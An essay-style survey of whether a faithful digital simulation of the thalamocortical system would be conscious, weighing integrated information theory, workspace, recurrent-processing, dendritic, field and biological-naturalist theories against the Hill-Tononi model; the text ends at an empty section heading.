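# Whether a digital simulation of the thalamocortical system would be conscious: integrated information theory, other causal-structure theories and functionalism

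## The question, the circuit and the computer that runs the simulation

The thalamocortical system consists of the cerebral cortex (the folded outer sheet of the brain), the thalamus (two egg-shaped masses of cells near the brain's centre) and the connections that run between them in both directions. Neuroscientists widely consider it central to human consciousness, meaning experience, such as what it feels like to see red or have a headache. A computer program can represent each neuron in such a system, calculate how it would respond to the others, and so reproduce the system's activity as numbers. Nobody has done this for a whole human brain in full detail. The question is whether a simulation that got every electrical pulse right would have experiences.

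Two people who know the same neuroscience and computer engineering can disagree about whether a digital simulation of the thalamocortical system would be conscious. One thinks that consciousness depends on what the brain computes, and that the simulation computes the same thing. The other thinks that it depends on how the parts of a physical object act on one another, and that the parts of the computer running the simulation interact very differently from those of a cortex. They can still agree on everything the simulation would do. If it had a simulated body and a voice, both would expect it to insist that it is conscious, because the original would, so observing its behaviour would not settle the question.

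### The thalamocortical system

Anatomists divide most of the cortex into six layers, numbered from the surface down. Layer 4 receives much of the input from the thalamus, and layers 5 and 6 send fibres back. The thalamus is made up of clusters of cells called nuclei. Relay nuclei pass signals from the senses to the cortex. For example, the lateral geniculate nucleus receives input from the eye and projects to the primary visual cortex. Higher-order nuclei get their main input from the cortex and project to other cortical areas, so one part of the cortex can signal another through the thalamus. A thin shell of inhibitory cells, the reticular nucleus, surrounds these nuclei and damps the relay cells. *Thalamocortical Oscillations in Sleep and Wakefulness* (1994) describes the thalamus as the main gateway to the cortex and the first point at which inhibition can block incoming signals during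 sleep.

The oldest evidence for tying consciousness to the thalamocortical system, rather than to the brain as a whole, comes from brain damage. Large injuries to both sides of the central thalamus can leave a patient in a coma, and so can widespread destruction of the cortex. The cerebellum holds 69 of the brain's 86 billion neurons, as Tononi and Koch (2014) point out in *Consciousness*, yet people who lose nearly all of it walk unsteadily and slur their speech but don't complain of any loss of experience. More evidence comes from sleep and anaesthesia. Researchers can send a magnetic pulse into the cortex from outside the skull and record the electrical response. In a conscious person, the response spreads widely and differs from place to place and moment to moment. In deep sleep and under several anaesthetics, it stays local or turns into one stereotyped wave, although the neurons keep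 firing. Tononi and Koch report that a single measure of the response's complexity fell in every condition of lost consciousness that researchers had tested and stayed high in every conscious subject.

This is good evidence about where to look, but it doesn't help us choose between the two answers. When a person falls into dreamless sleep, what the cortex computes and how its neurons act on one another change at the same time. People who favour computation and people who favour physical cause and effect can therefore both accept every result in the previous paragraph. The simulation is a useful case because it seems to preserve the computation without the physical arrangement that used to carry it out.

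### Target, model and machine

Arguments about simulated brains easily go wrong when they use the word "simulation" for different things. The *target* is the biological circuit being simulated. The *model* is the equations and variables that represent the circuit's neurons, the synapses (junctions) between them, and their activity. The *machine* is the physical computer that runs the model, with its transistors, logic gates, memory, clock and wiring. For instance, "the simulation has feedback loops" is true of many models, but may be false of the machine, or true in a quite different way.

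A real model will make these easier to distinguish than a thought experiment would. *Modeling sleep and wakefulness in the thalamocortical system* (Hill and Tononi, 2005) describes a model of part of a cat's visual system, built to explain how the brain passes from waking to sleep and where the slow waves of deep sleep come from. In its waking mode, the model's neurons fire irregularly and respond selectively to visual stimuli, while its sleep mode produces slow oscillations much like those recorded from living tissue. Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist at the University of Wisconsin, therefore knows such models first-hand, and he also founded integrated information theory, the best-known theory on which a simulated brain would *not* be conscious.

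*Visualizing Network Connectivity with ConnPlotter* (Plesser and Nordlie, 2009) reprints the pages where Hill and Tononi describe the circuit. It represents a patch of primary visual cortex of about 0.8 square centimetres, a second visual area roughly half that size, and the associated parts of the thalamus and reticular nucleus. The model has three cortical layers instead of the anatomical six because it merges layers 2 and 3, merges layers 5 and 6, and omits layer 1. Its primary area has two grids of 40 by 40 points, one for cells that prefer vertical lines and one for cells that prefer horizontal lines. Each point has nine model neurons, two excitatory and one inhibitory in each layer, for a total of 28,800. The secondary area has 24,300 neurons on three smaller grids. With the thalamus and reticular nucleus, the model has about 60,600 neurons, if the secondary thalamus has two at each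 point as the primary thalamus does. Other descriptions give slightly more neurons. The Fields Institute's *Wakefulness and Sleep*, the abstract of a talk on the model, gives about 65,000 neurons and 6 million connections.

The circuit contains all the loops. The primary thalamus excites layer 4 and the deep layers. Layer 4 excites the upper layers, which excite the deep layers, and the deep layers project back up. The first visual area projects forward to the second, and the second projects back. Deep cortical cells also excite the secondary thalamus, by the higher-order route described above.

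The model is a coarse approximation of the cat's thalamocortical system. Each grid point represents a column of about 94 real neurons, so each model neuron represents roughly ten. A third of the model's cortical neurons are inhibitory, compared with about a fifth in the cat. The argument depends more on what kind of thing a model neuron is than on these simplifications, because people who deny that simulations are conscious are willing to assume that a simulation is as detailed as anyone likes.

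Plesser (2016), in *The Hill-Tononi Neuron and Synapse Models*, worked the equations out from the paper and from Hill's original code, and corrected several misprints on the way. The central one describes the voltage *V* across the neuron's membrane:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \frac{-g_{NaL}(V-E_{Na}) - g_{KL}(V-E_K) + I_{syn} + I_{int}}{\tau_m} - \frac{g_{spike}(V-E_K)}{\tau_{spike}}$$

The first two terms are leak currents. Sodium leaking through the membrane pulls *V* up towards +30 millivolts (E<sub>Na</sub>), and potassium pulls it down towards −90 (E<sub>K</sub>); the two *g*'s set how strongly each one pulls. I<sub>syn</sub> is the input from other neurons. I<sub>int</sub> is the total current through some of the neuron's own special channels, and τ<sub>m</sub> sets how slowly the voltage responds to all these currents. The last term lowers the voltage just after a spike, the brief pulse by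 which a neuron signals to others, and is zero the rest of the time.

A second variable, the threshold θ, drifts back to its resting value whenever something has displaced it:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{\theta-\theta_{eq}}{\tau_\theta}$$

When *V* reaches θ, the neuron spikes. Both variables then jump to +30 millivolts, and the neuron cannot spike again for a short refractory period. Each spike opens channels in the receiving neurons, and the effect of these channels rises and then dies away. In the original code, each spike also uses up about an eighth of the transmitter left in the synapse, and the supply recovers with a time constant of half a second.

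### One time step on an ordinary processor

A digital computer cannot follow these equations continuously, so Hill's program advanced the whole network in steps of 0.25 milliseconds of simulated time. We can see what happens physically during one step by following how a single-core processor updates one excitatory cortical neuron, say number 1,000, which is at rest at −70 millivolts.

The processor reads the neuron's variables from memory into registers, small stores next to the arithmetic circuits. It adds up the synaptic input due at this step; suppose the sum is 50 in the model's units. It then updates the channel variables, followed by the voltage and the threshold, as in the original code. If the special channels are switched off to keep the sums easy, the two leaks cancel exactly at −70 millivolts. With a τ<sub>m</sub> of 16 milliseconds, the voltage climbs from there at 50/16, or about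 3.1 millivolts per millisecond. After a quarter of a millisecond it reaches about −69.2. The processor compares this with the threshold of −51; the voltage is lower, so the neuron does not spike. The processor overwrites the old voltage in memory with −69.2 and goes on to neuron 1,001.

If the input stays at 50, neuron 1,000 creeps upward in this way and reaches its threshold on the thirty-third visit, a little over 8 milliseconds after the input began. (The 8-millisecond figure comes from one of Plesser's tests of the equations.) The program then delivers the spike by going down a list of the neuron's connections. Each entry identifies a receiving neuron and gives a weight and a delay. For each entry, the program adds the weight to the input that the receiving neuron will get at some later step.

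The simulation has no wiring beyond that list. *NEST spatial example* (Plesser, 2012), a tutorial that rebuilds a simplified version of the network in the simulation software NEST, describes the software's synapse models as "connectors which store information about connection weights and delays". In this version, a spike from the deep cortical layers takes between 7.5 and 8.5 milliseconds to reach the reticular nucleus. In a cat, the delay occurs because the spike has to travel down a fibre. Nothing travels for 8 milliseconds in the computer, because the program stores the delay as a number and uses it to choose the simulation step at which to add another number.

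The neurons, for their part, share their machinery. One simulated second takes 4,000 steps, so a network of 60,600 neurons means some 240 million trips round this loop, and on a single core every one of them goes through the same few adders and multipliers. Neuron 1,000 has some memory cells to itself. It has no arithmetic to itself. Two neurons that fire together in the model get their turns at different times in the machine, and the order of the turns is arbitrary: since a spike takes effect only after its delay, the program could work through the neurons backwards and get the same result. (A processor with many cores handles many neurons at once, but it still has vastly fewer arithmetic circuits than a large model has neurons.)

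The model can switch from waking to sleep without any change in the computer's wiring. Hill and Tononi found that increasing the potassium leak, g<sub>KL</sub>, is enough to cause the switch. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.85, the range given in their paper, lowers the resting voltage from −70 to about −78 millivolts, counting the leak terms alone. In a brain, this change happens across a great many membranes, under the influence of chemicals such as acetylcholine. To simulate it, someone changes a stored parameter, and the computer then runs the same instructions as before on the same circuits, which it would also use to run payroll software.

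The stored states of the model's neurons do physically affect one another. The −69.2 in memory is a pattern of electric charge. Had it been −50, the processor would have taken a different branch, gone down the list of connections and altered other patterns of charge, and some other neuron's stored voltage would have been different a few milliseconds of simulated time later. This chain of causes from one neuron's memory cells to another's runs through a shared processor, unlike any chain of causes in a cat's brain. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether that difference matters.

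### Two views of the running simulation

Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, whatever the material. *Does neural computation feel like something?* identifies its built-in assumption as substrate independence, meaning that if neurons and transistors can both do the computation, the difference between them does not matter. The same article notes that much of the human brain's computing is unconscious, so a functionalist does not have to attribute experience to every program and can deny it to the Hill-Tononi model, which covers a small part of a cat's visual system. But a functionalist must accept that if a brain is conscious because of some computation, a machine that performs that computation is conscious too.

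Functionalists disagree about how closely a machine must match a brain to have a mind. Some think *functional equivalence* is enough, meaning that the two systems give the same outputs for the same inputs. A neuron-by-neuron simulation also matches the brain's sequence of internal states, with each simulated voltage rising and falling when the real one would. A functionalist who thinks a lookup table that converses perfectly would be mindless can therefore still think that a detailed brain simulation has a mind.

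A *causal-structure theory* holds that consciousness depends on how a system's parts physically affect one another, and not only on the system's input-output function. Integrated information theory (IIT) is the most thoroughly worked-out example. Tononi proposes that an experience is identical to the cause-effect structure specified by a maximally irreducible physical system. "Irreducible" means, roughly, that the parts do something together that they would no longer do if the connections between them were cut. The theory's measure of this is system integrated information (φs). On this view, one cannot tell whether a computer is conscious from a description of its program. One has to identify the computer's physical parts and establish how each affects the others.

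Tononi and Koch's argument does not limit consciousness to biological tissue. In a note to the 2014 version of their essay, they allow that a neuromorphic computer, one whose hardware itself models the brain's neurons, could one day approach the human level of consciousness. Such a machine would have physical circuits where the Hill-Tononi program has entries in a list. Their objection is to software on a conventional digital computer.

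Koch, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute in Seattle, states the case against simulations most plainly in his essay with Tononi. They imagine a computer that reproduces the biophysics of the neurons and synapses in the relevant part of a human brain, as well as the person's behaviour. They concede that a functionalist has even more reason than usual to call this computer conscious, but they answer, in the published version of *Consciousness*, that "a simulation of our conscious brain will not have consciousness".

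Tononi and Koch have two reasons, one about the model and one about the machine that runs it. The model, they think, is merely virtual. Consciousness requires real power to bring about effects, and simulated neurons have no more of it than a simulated star has gravity. The machine is as real as a brain, so it needs its own assessment, transistor by transistor. Tononi and Koch suspect that the computer would break down into many tiny systems, each with very little integrated information, rather than form one large unified system. A logic gate connects to only a few others, whereas a cortical neuron has thousands of connections. They also expect the cause-effect power of such circuits to peak at the very fast pace of the computer's clock, far from the tenth of a second or so at which they place human experience.

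In the abstract of the 2014 version, Tononi and Koch write that digital computers, even ones running faithful simulations of the human brain, "would experience next to nothing", so "nothing" slightly overstates their view. According to IIT, very simple circuits can have a trace of experience, and a computer might contain many such separate traces. Still, nobody in the computer would see what the simulated person claims to see. In 2014 this conclusion was a conjecture based on the general character of digital circuits, and Tononi and Koch had not calculated it for any computer.

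A functionalist will object to both reasons. "Virtual" seems the wrong word when the stored voltages in a real machine do affect one another by way of the processor. The comparison with a star doesn't help much either. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* replies to such comparisons that gravity depends on mass, whereas consciousness may depend on internal organization. The functionalist also asks why anyone should describe the machine at the level of transistors, when the same computer can be described as sixty thousand neurons exciting and inhibiting each other. IIT has a rule for choosing between such descriptions, but the functionalist sees no reason to accept it.

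Tononi and Koch grant that a simulation can be as faithful as anyone likes, so some functionalist replies don't answer their argument. *Interfacing consciousness* mentions the reply that a sufficiently fine-grained simulation could reproduce any physical system, and that consciousness could then run on that "virtual machine". But adding ion channels, or individual molecules, to the Hill-Tononi model would only give the processor more numbers to read and write with the same circuits. To answer Tononi and Koch, a functionalist has to show either that the physical machine, despite computing the result indirectly, has the kind of organization that makes the brain conscious, or that consciousness never depended on the physical organization that the machine lacks.

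## Finding out whether a theory assesses the model or the machine

Functionalists and defenders of IIT disagree about whether the simulation would be conscious because functionalists assess the model, while defenders of IIT assess the machine running it. Most other scientists with a theory of consciousness never had to choose between the two, because they were explaining brains, where the computation, the wiring and the living tissue always occur together.

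We can illustrate the choice by imagining two replacements for a person's thalamocortical system. In the first, the *electronic brain*, an engineer replaces every neuron with a small circuit that responds as the neuron did, and every fibre with a wire. The material has changed, but each part still acts directly on the same parts as before. In the second, the *program*, the engineer runs the same computation on an ordinary processor instead, which preserves the computation but not the direct interactions between parts.

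If a theory's condition for consciousness fails in the electronic brain, the theory concerns a physical or biological property that a computer lacks. If the condition holds in the electronic brain but fails for the program, the theory concerns physical causal organization. And if the condition holds for both, the theory concerns the computation, and anyone who accepts it should expect a good enough simulation to be conscious. (The philosopher David Chalmers used a similar replacement of neurons to argue for functionalism. Here it only sorts theories.)

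Other researchers have proposed finer classifications. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, classify objections to digital consciousness by the three levels at which the vision scientist David Marr described information processing: the function a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, look for the coarsest description of a system that still contains everything consciousness depends on. They split Marr's physical level because it included both IIT and theories about living bodies, which have little else in common. The example of the electronic brain also distinguishes IIT from theories about living bodies.

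When a theory about computation is said to "assess the model", it still assesses a running computer, but only by the features that the model describes. A simulation can fail such a theory's condition simply because the target system never met it or the model left something out. The Hill-Tononi model of the cat's visual system fails several conditions in this way.

### Workspace theory and the dynamic core

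The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed the global neuronal workspace theory from an idea of the psychologist Bernard Baars. Many specialised systems in the brain, or modules, work in parallel on their own tasks, mostly unconsciously. They share a workspace that can hold very little at a time. Representations compete to enter it, and a winner becomes available to all the modules, so that a person can talk about it, remember it and plan around it. On this theory, a conscious state is a representation in the workspace. The workspace is a network of neurons that originates largely in frontal and parietal cortex, and a representation enters it through a sudden, all-or-nothing rise in activity called ignition. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023), a report that turns theories like this one into checklists for judging AI, puts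 the widespread activity at about 250 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus.

Workspace theory's condition for consciousness is that information wins a competition and then becomes available everywhere. Neurons do this in the brain, but circuits or a program could do it too. The theory therefore assesses the model, and a faithful simulation of a whole human thalamocortical system would pass, because the original does. Dehaene himself came close to this conclusion in 2017, when he, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider wrote about whether machines could be conscious. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth's 2025 case for the opposing side, cites them among those who think that AI could become conscious, if it isn't already. But they were writing about machines in general, so the verdict on a simulated brain is an inference from what they wrote.

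The Hill-Tononi model fails the test because it has two visual areas that signal to each other but no systems for speech, memory or planning that could receive a broadcast. A living slab of cat cortex of the same extent would fail for the same reason.

A workspace theorist might still worry about two features of the machine. Butlin and colleagues' checklist requires modules that can work in parallel, but a single core runs only one operation at a time. The machine may also be slow. If each of the 240 million neuron updates in a simulated second takes a ten-millionth of a second, the simulated second lasts 24 real ones, and an ignition due 300 milliseconds after a stimulus occurs about seven seconds after it.

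Campero and colleagues treat demands for parallelism or correct timing as amendments to computational functionalism that break with some definitions of the view but not with its spirit. They relay a puzzle from their co-author Derek Shiller, who asks whether pausing a computation for a thousand years in the middle of an experience would stretch the experience or leave the subject feeling nothing in between. Slowness shouldn't matter much for the workspace, at least, because the simulated modules slow down together with it. Measured in simulated time, the information arrives as promptly as it does in a brain.

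Butlin and colleagues suggest that our confidence in a system's consciousness should depend on how closely its processes resemble those in a theory, on our confidence in the theory, and on our confidence in computational functionalism. A faithful simulation scores as high as possible on resemblance, so the other two factors determine how confident we should be. The evidence for workspace theory gives little support to functionalism, because it comes from comparing what people see consciously with what they process unconsciously, and in all these people the workspace was made of living tissue. Some researchers also take the theory to explain only *access consciousness*, the availability of information for reasoning and report. If so, it implies nothing about whether a simulation would have experiences.

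The dynamic core is harder to place. Gerald Edelman, an immunologist who turned to neuroscience, and Tononi proposed in 1998 that the neurons behind a person's experience form a shifting cluster, mostly within the thalamocortical system. For some hundreds of milliseconds, these neurons interact much more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain. The cluster must also be capable of a great many different states, which is why the monotonous waves of deep sleep don't qualify. One can look for such a cluster *S* by comparing how much its members' activity hangs together with how much it shares with the remaining neurons *R*:

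$$CI(S) = \frac{\sum_i H(s_i) - H(S)}{MI(S;R)}$$

*H* is entropy, the uncertainty in bits about the state of a neuron or group of neurons. If two neurons each fire in half of the time steps, and always together, each has an entropy of one bit and so does the pair, so the top line is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If they fired independently, it would be zero. *MI* is mutual information, which measures how much the activity of *S* reveals about that of *R*.

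This ratio depends only on records of activity, so it is the same for a brain and a perfect simulation of it, because their recorded spikes are the same. The processor handles the neurons one after another, but a record made at the end of each time step doesn't show this. Someone could also compute the ratio for the machine's transistors and would get a quite different number. Edelman and Tononi didn't need a rule about which units to measure, because neurons were the obvious choice in a brain. If we measure the simulated neurons, the simulation has a dynamic core, but we are inferring this verdict and choosing the units ourselves.

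Tononi's later theory, IIT, does include such a rule, and it assesses the machine. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) cites an IIT analysis by Findlay and colleagues in which a computer is equivalent to the system it simulates in function but not in experience.

### Recurrent processing: loops in the program and loops in the wiring

When light reaches the eye, activity spreads quickly from the lower visual areas to the higher ones. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme calls this the feedforward sweep. It is enough to pick out features and categorise objects, but his recurrent processing theory holds that it is unconscious and that experience begins when the higher areas send signals back to the lower ones. Part of the evidence comes from backward masking, in which an experimenter flashes an image and immediately follows it with another. People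 don't see the first image, but its features can still influence what they do next. Magnetic pulses over the visual cortex provide similar evidence. Lamme also argues that some visual tasks, such as separating a figure from its background, need feedback.

This theory fits the running example better than workspace theory does, because it doesn't require a frontal cortex, speech or planning, and because the Hill-Tononi model contains the loop Lamme describes, from the first visual area to the second and back. If a loop in the model is enough, even this small simulation is a candidate for some kind of visual experience. Whether it is enough depends on what "recurrent" means.

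A simple loop can be made from one unit that keeps half of its old value at each step and adds an input of 1. Starting from 0, it goes to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. Three units in a row produce the same values if the first receives 0 and each unit halves what it receives, adds 1 and passes the result on. No unit in the row receives its own output. Butlin and colleagues would say that both arrangements have *algorithmic recurrence*, because both apply the same operation repeatedly to its own results. Only the single unit also has *implementational recurrence*, in which individual physical neurons process information repeatedly because their own output comes back to them. A feedforward network with enough layers can copy any finite run of a network with loops in this way, and critics of causal-structure theories base the unfolding argument on this fact.

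Hill and Tononi's program clearly has algorithmic recurrence. It's less obvious what to say about the wiring.

Lamme's test has to require physical loops in the right places, with a physical part for each visual area or each neuron. If any physical loop counted, payroll software would pass, because a computer's processor keeps reading from memory and writing back to it. Butlin and colleagues therefore think that implementational recurrence would require giving each neuron its own components. The program fails that standard because its neurons share adders and multipliers.

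A functionalist could answer that neuron 1,000 does have components of its own, the memory cells that hold its voltage, and that their current contents affect their later contents. This is true, but only because Hill's program overwrites old values. A programmer could change it to write every new voltage to a fresh place in memory and keep the old ones. At eight bytes each, the voltages would fill about two gigabytes per simulated second, which a laptop could store for a while. The model would behave exactly as before, but no memory cell would influence its own later contents. It's hard to believe that this change in memory management would make a cat-like experience vanish. So memory cells look like the wrong place to find the loops that matter, and anyone who thinks the loops must be in the wiring should require real neuron-sized circuits.

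Lamme has not insisted on that. Butlin and colleagues report that he suggested, in personal communication, that the theory can take the weaker, algorithmic form. He also suggested a biological form, in which feedback in the brain matters because it recruits particular neurotransmitters and receptors that help synapses change. Adrien Doerig and colleagues, who criticise the theory, took it to be about wiring. Chandaria and colleagues class it as computational, but they count the "causal topology" of the processing as part of the computation. That phrase could describe loops in either the algorithm or the chip.

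The theory thus comes in three versions. The electronic brain and the program both satisfy the algorithmic version, but only the electronic brain satisfies the wiring version. Neither satisfies the biological version unless the engineer also finds a way to supply the chemistry.

Masking and magnetic pulses can't distinguish these versions, because interrupting feedback in a living brain disturbs the algorithm, the wiring and the chemistry together. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has raised a similar worry about applying human theories to animals: human data can show that a process is sufficient in us, but not how loosely we can describe it and still have something sufficient. Lamme's supporting arguments do more to separate the versions. If feedback matters because it separates figure from ground, that favours the algorithmic version, since a program with the right loop does that too. His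 suggestion that feedback differs from the forward sweep in some basic neural mechanism favours the biological version. Neither argument specifically supports the version based on wiring alone, so someone drawn to it probably has IIT's reasons rather than Lamme's.

Butlin and colleagues put algorithmic recurrence on their checklist partly because of Lamme's evidence. They also argued that to experience change, such as a tune playing or a bird crossing the garden, a system has to keep information about the past and let it affect what happens next. An algorithmic loop is enough for this. They left out the other versions for practical reasons, without refuting them. Standard AI methods don't give each neuron its own hardware, and if a specifically biological mechanism is necessary, no artificial system can be conscious, so there would be nothing to check.

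Their 2025 follow-up, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, keeps the general method of deriving indicators from theories and using them to adjust one's confidence that a system is conscious. It again singles out computational functionalist theories as having testable implications for AI. A commentary on it, Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper*, shows how people now tend to understand the feedback condition. It classes transformers, the networks behind most chatbots, as purely feedforward, although they "sort of" simulate feedback when they read their own output. Mamba, an alternative design from 2023, likely does have feedback. Both designs run on the same sort of chip, so the difference between them is in the algorithm. In this sense, the Hill-Tononi program has feedback, and Lamme's theory gives it some chance of experience.

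### Is a simulated calcium spike a calcium spike?

In Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum's dendritic integration theory, conscious processing depends on a coupling within individual cells, the large pyramidal cells of layer 5. Each has a cell body deep in the cortex and a long dendrite, or input branch, that climbs to the surface. Signals from the senses arrive mainly near the cell body, and feedback from other cortical areas arrives mainly at the top of the dendrite. Strong input at the top can set off a calcium spike, an electrical surge that lasts tens of milliseconds. Input from the higher-order thalamus controls whether the surge reaches the cell body. When it does, the cell combines sensory signals with predictions from the rest of the cortex and fires in a burst. Suzuki and Larkum found in mice that anaesthetics break this coupling between the two ends of the cell, although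 the cells stay alive and active.

The Hill-Tononi model lacks this coupling because each model neuron has a single voltage, and so has no two ends to couple. The model also omits layer 1, where much of the feedback arrives. On this theory, the model is inadequate because of these omissions, regardless of whether a computer could be conscious.

A modeller could repair it by giving each layer 5 cell a voltage *V<sub>b</sub>* for the body and another, *V<sub>t</sub>*, for the top. A textbook simplification of the body's equation, much cruder than a real cell, is

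$$\tau\frac{dV_b}{dt} = -(V_b - V_{rest}) + I_b + g_c\,(V_t - V_b)$$

where *I<sub>b</sub>* is the sensory input and *g<sub>c</sub>* is the strength of the coupling, which rises when the thalamus is active. Suppose there is no sensory input, and a calcium spike holds the top 40 millivolts above rest. The body then settles at *g<sub>c</sub>*/(1 + *g<sub>c</sub>*) of that. With a weak coupling of 0.1, it rises by less than 4 millivolts, from −70 to about −66, and nothing happens. With a coupling of 1, it rises by 20 millivolts to −50, just past the threshold of −51 that the Hill-Tononi neurons have, and the cell fires. The model now has a thalamic gate that works.

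On the processor, the coupling is a subtraction and a multiplication, done by the same circuits that do everything else. The calcium spike is a stored number that goes up and stays up for a while, and no calcium enters anything. This raises the question of whether the computer contains an instance of the mechanism or just a description of one.

Whether the computer has the mechanism depends on what counts as an instance of it. If dendritic coupling is anything that lets feedback have an effect only while the thalamus permits it, the computer has it, because the stored number for the top of the cell actually changes the stored number for the body, and does so only when the thalamic number is high. Chandaria and colleagues give a similar example of a program that mimics a pocket calculator, which actually adds rather than merely describing addition. But if dendritic coupling means that two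 ends of one physical cell act on each other through the membrane between them, the electronic brain might have it (given suitable circuits) and the program would not. If calcium ions matter for what they do chemically inside the cell, neither has it.

The theory's explanation doesn't seem to need calcium's chemistry, because the coupling matters for bringing two streams of information together. That favours the generous reading, though other work by the theory's proponents leans away from it. Aru, Larkum and James Shine wrote about artificial consciousness in 2023, and Campero and colleagues summarise their argument as a contrast between language models and brains. On this summary, brains are much more integrated, including through the thalamus and across levels from the cell upwards, and they tie the outside world to an organism's own needs, so that it has "skin in the game". Campero and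 colleagues class this as an objection that makes digital consciousness unlikely without making it impossible, and Aru is one of them, so he presumably accepts the label. But language models have no layer 5 cells, simulated or otherwise, so an objection to them does not automatically apply to a program that reproduces every dendrite.

Aru and Larkum, writing with Gidon on whether neural computation feels like anything, raised a worry that does apply here. They argued that experience should depend only on what the brain actually does, whereas whether a system is computing depends partly on what it would have done with other inputs. Anyone who accepts this argument would find the generous reading hard to accept, but the argument doesn't settle whether simulated dendrites count, so it is still unclear whether the simulation would be conscious under the theory.

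### Fields, living bodies and continuous quantities

Active neurons produce an electromagnetic field that spreads through the surrounding tissue. Johnjoe McFadden, a geneticist at the University of Surrey, identifies consciousness with information in this field, mainly because he thinks this explains why experience is unified. The colour of a ball and its movement involve neurons in different places, yet we experience one moving red ball. A field is a single thing that brings together information from many places almost instantly. McFadden doesn't deny that synapses do much of the brain's information processing.

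According to Campero and colleagues, McFadden explicitly predicts that AI on conventional computers will never be conscious, and the prediction extends to a simulated brain. A modeller can add the brain's electromagnetic field to the equations, but the stored numbers that represent the field do not spread through space as the field does. The processor has its own field, but the shape of that field follows the layout of the chip, and engineers take care that it doesn't disturb the logic. On this theory the electronic brain would probably not be conscious either, unless someone arranged its circuits to generate the right field, which McFadden's argument does not rule out.

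The evidence for the field theory is also compatible with functionalism. Earl Miller's laboratory found that different neurons maintain a memory from trial to trial, and Miller concludes that the electric field is the stable element. Other researchers found that neurons in an animal's visual system fired together when the animal attended to a stimulus and out of step when it didn't. A program can reproduce both a stable pattern across changing neurons and neurons firing together.

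John Searle, the philosopher who named biological naturalism, held that consciousness is a biological process like digestion and that running a program is never enough to produce it. A computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet, he pointed out, and he concluded that simulating a brain would not make a computer conscious. But he allowed that a material other than brain tissue could produce consciousness if it had the same causal powers as the brain. His view therefore leaves open whether an electronic brain could be conscious, since that depends on whether silicon can have those powers.

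The storm comparison proves as little by itself as the earlier one with a star's gravity. Chandaria and colleagues compare the simulated storm with a simulated calculator and conclude that Searle's comparison assumes an answer to whether consciousness is more like the storm or the calculation. Seth, a prominent biological naturalist, is a co-author of the paper, which also cites him for a similar argument, so he doesn't rely on the storm comparison. Kanai and Ma conclude that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious has to identify something relevant that it lacks. Saying "it's only a simulation" doesn't meet this requirement, though McFadden's argument does, whether or not he is right.

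Seth's candidate is the regulation of a living body. An animal has to keep its temperature, chemistry and energy within bounds or it dies, and Seth thinks that conscious experience arises from this task. Single cells also have to keep themselves alive, so, as Campero and colleagues explain his view, there is no clear line in the brain between software and hardware.

One could reply by also simulating the body, including an energy variable that the simulated brain must keep above zero. Butlin and colleagues describe a similar system and point out that it might do everything right to protect this variable, but if the variable fell to zero, the simulated animal would starve while the machine kept running. The machine's electricity comes from outside and doesn't depend on how the system behaves. On Seth's view this difference matters, and one has to examine the machine and its surroundings to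 find it. A functionalist sees two systems that perform the same computation and doubts that the source of the electricity could matter to experience.

Seth begins his 2025 article by granting that nobody can currently give a definitive answer, because researchers don't agree on the minimal conditions for consciousness. He concludes that the simulation is an unlikely candidate for consciousness, which is a weaker claim than Searle's.

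Borjan Milinkovic and Aru's view is hard to fit into this scheme. They think the brain computes, but in a way that depends on its biology, using continuous quantities and inseparable levels of organization. Taking a neuron's voltage from 63 to 64 millivolts, for example, requires about as much extra charge as taking it from 64 to 65. In a computer's memory, the step from 63 to 64 flips seven binary digits and the step from 64 to 65 flips one, so the size of the physical change no longer corresponds to the size of the change it represents. If consciousness requires the brain's way of representing quantities, the program lacks something necessary for consciousness even though it gets the right answers. The electronic brain might meet this requirement if its circuits used continuous voltages.

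Much depends on whether the continuity has any effect that small digital steps can't reproduce. Campero and colleagues leave this open. Mathematicians have found differential equations whose solutions no digital computer can calculate, but nobody has shown that such equations govern neurons, let alone that consciousness needs them. A modeller who finds quarter-millisecond steps too coarse for the equations of the Hill-Tononi neuron can use smaller ones. To show that something important is still missing, Milinkovic and Aru would have to argue, as Tononi does, that how a machine physically computes its numbers matters in itself.

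The table gives each theory's verdict on a faithful simulation of a whole thalamocortical system, run on a conventional digital computer.

| Theory | Object assessed | Verdict | Who drew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global neuronal workspace | Model | Conscious | Inferred from Dehaene, Lau and Kouider on machines in general |
| Dynamic core | Activity of the simulated neurons, if one chooses those units | Conscious | Inferred |
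| IIT | Machine | Almost no consciousness | Tononi and Koch |
| Recurrent processing, algorithmic version | Model | Conscious, at least visually | Inferred; Lamme allows this version |
| Recurrent processing, wiring version | Machine | Not conscious | Inferred |
| Recurrent processing, biological version | Living tissue | Not conscious | Inferred; Lamme also suggests this version |
| Dendritic integration | Model or cell, depending on what counts as coupling | Open | Not drawn by Aru, Suzuki and Larkum |
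| Electromagnetic field theory | The machine's physical field | Not conscious | McFadden, for AI on conventional computers |
| Biological naturalism (Searle) | The physical system's causal powers | Not conscious | Searle |
| Biological naturalism (Seth) | Living body | Unlikely to be conscious | Seth, as a matter of likelihood |
| Biological computation (Milinkovic and Aru) | The brain's continuous, many-levelled processes | Doubtful | Inferred |

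## How integrated information theory assesses a physical system

IIT has a procedure for testing conjectures like Tononi and Koch's, and *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets it out in full. The procedure requires a list of physical parts and the probabilities of what each part will do next. Anyone can carry it out on a small enough system, and can do so by hand if the system has only two parts. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, 2025) has since changed one step, and the change matters a good deal for digital circuits.

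### From experience to physical requirements

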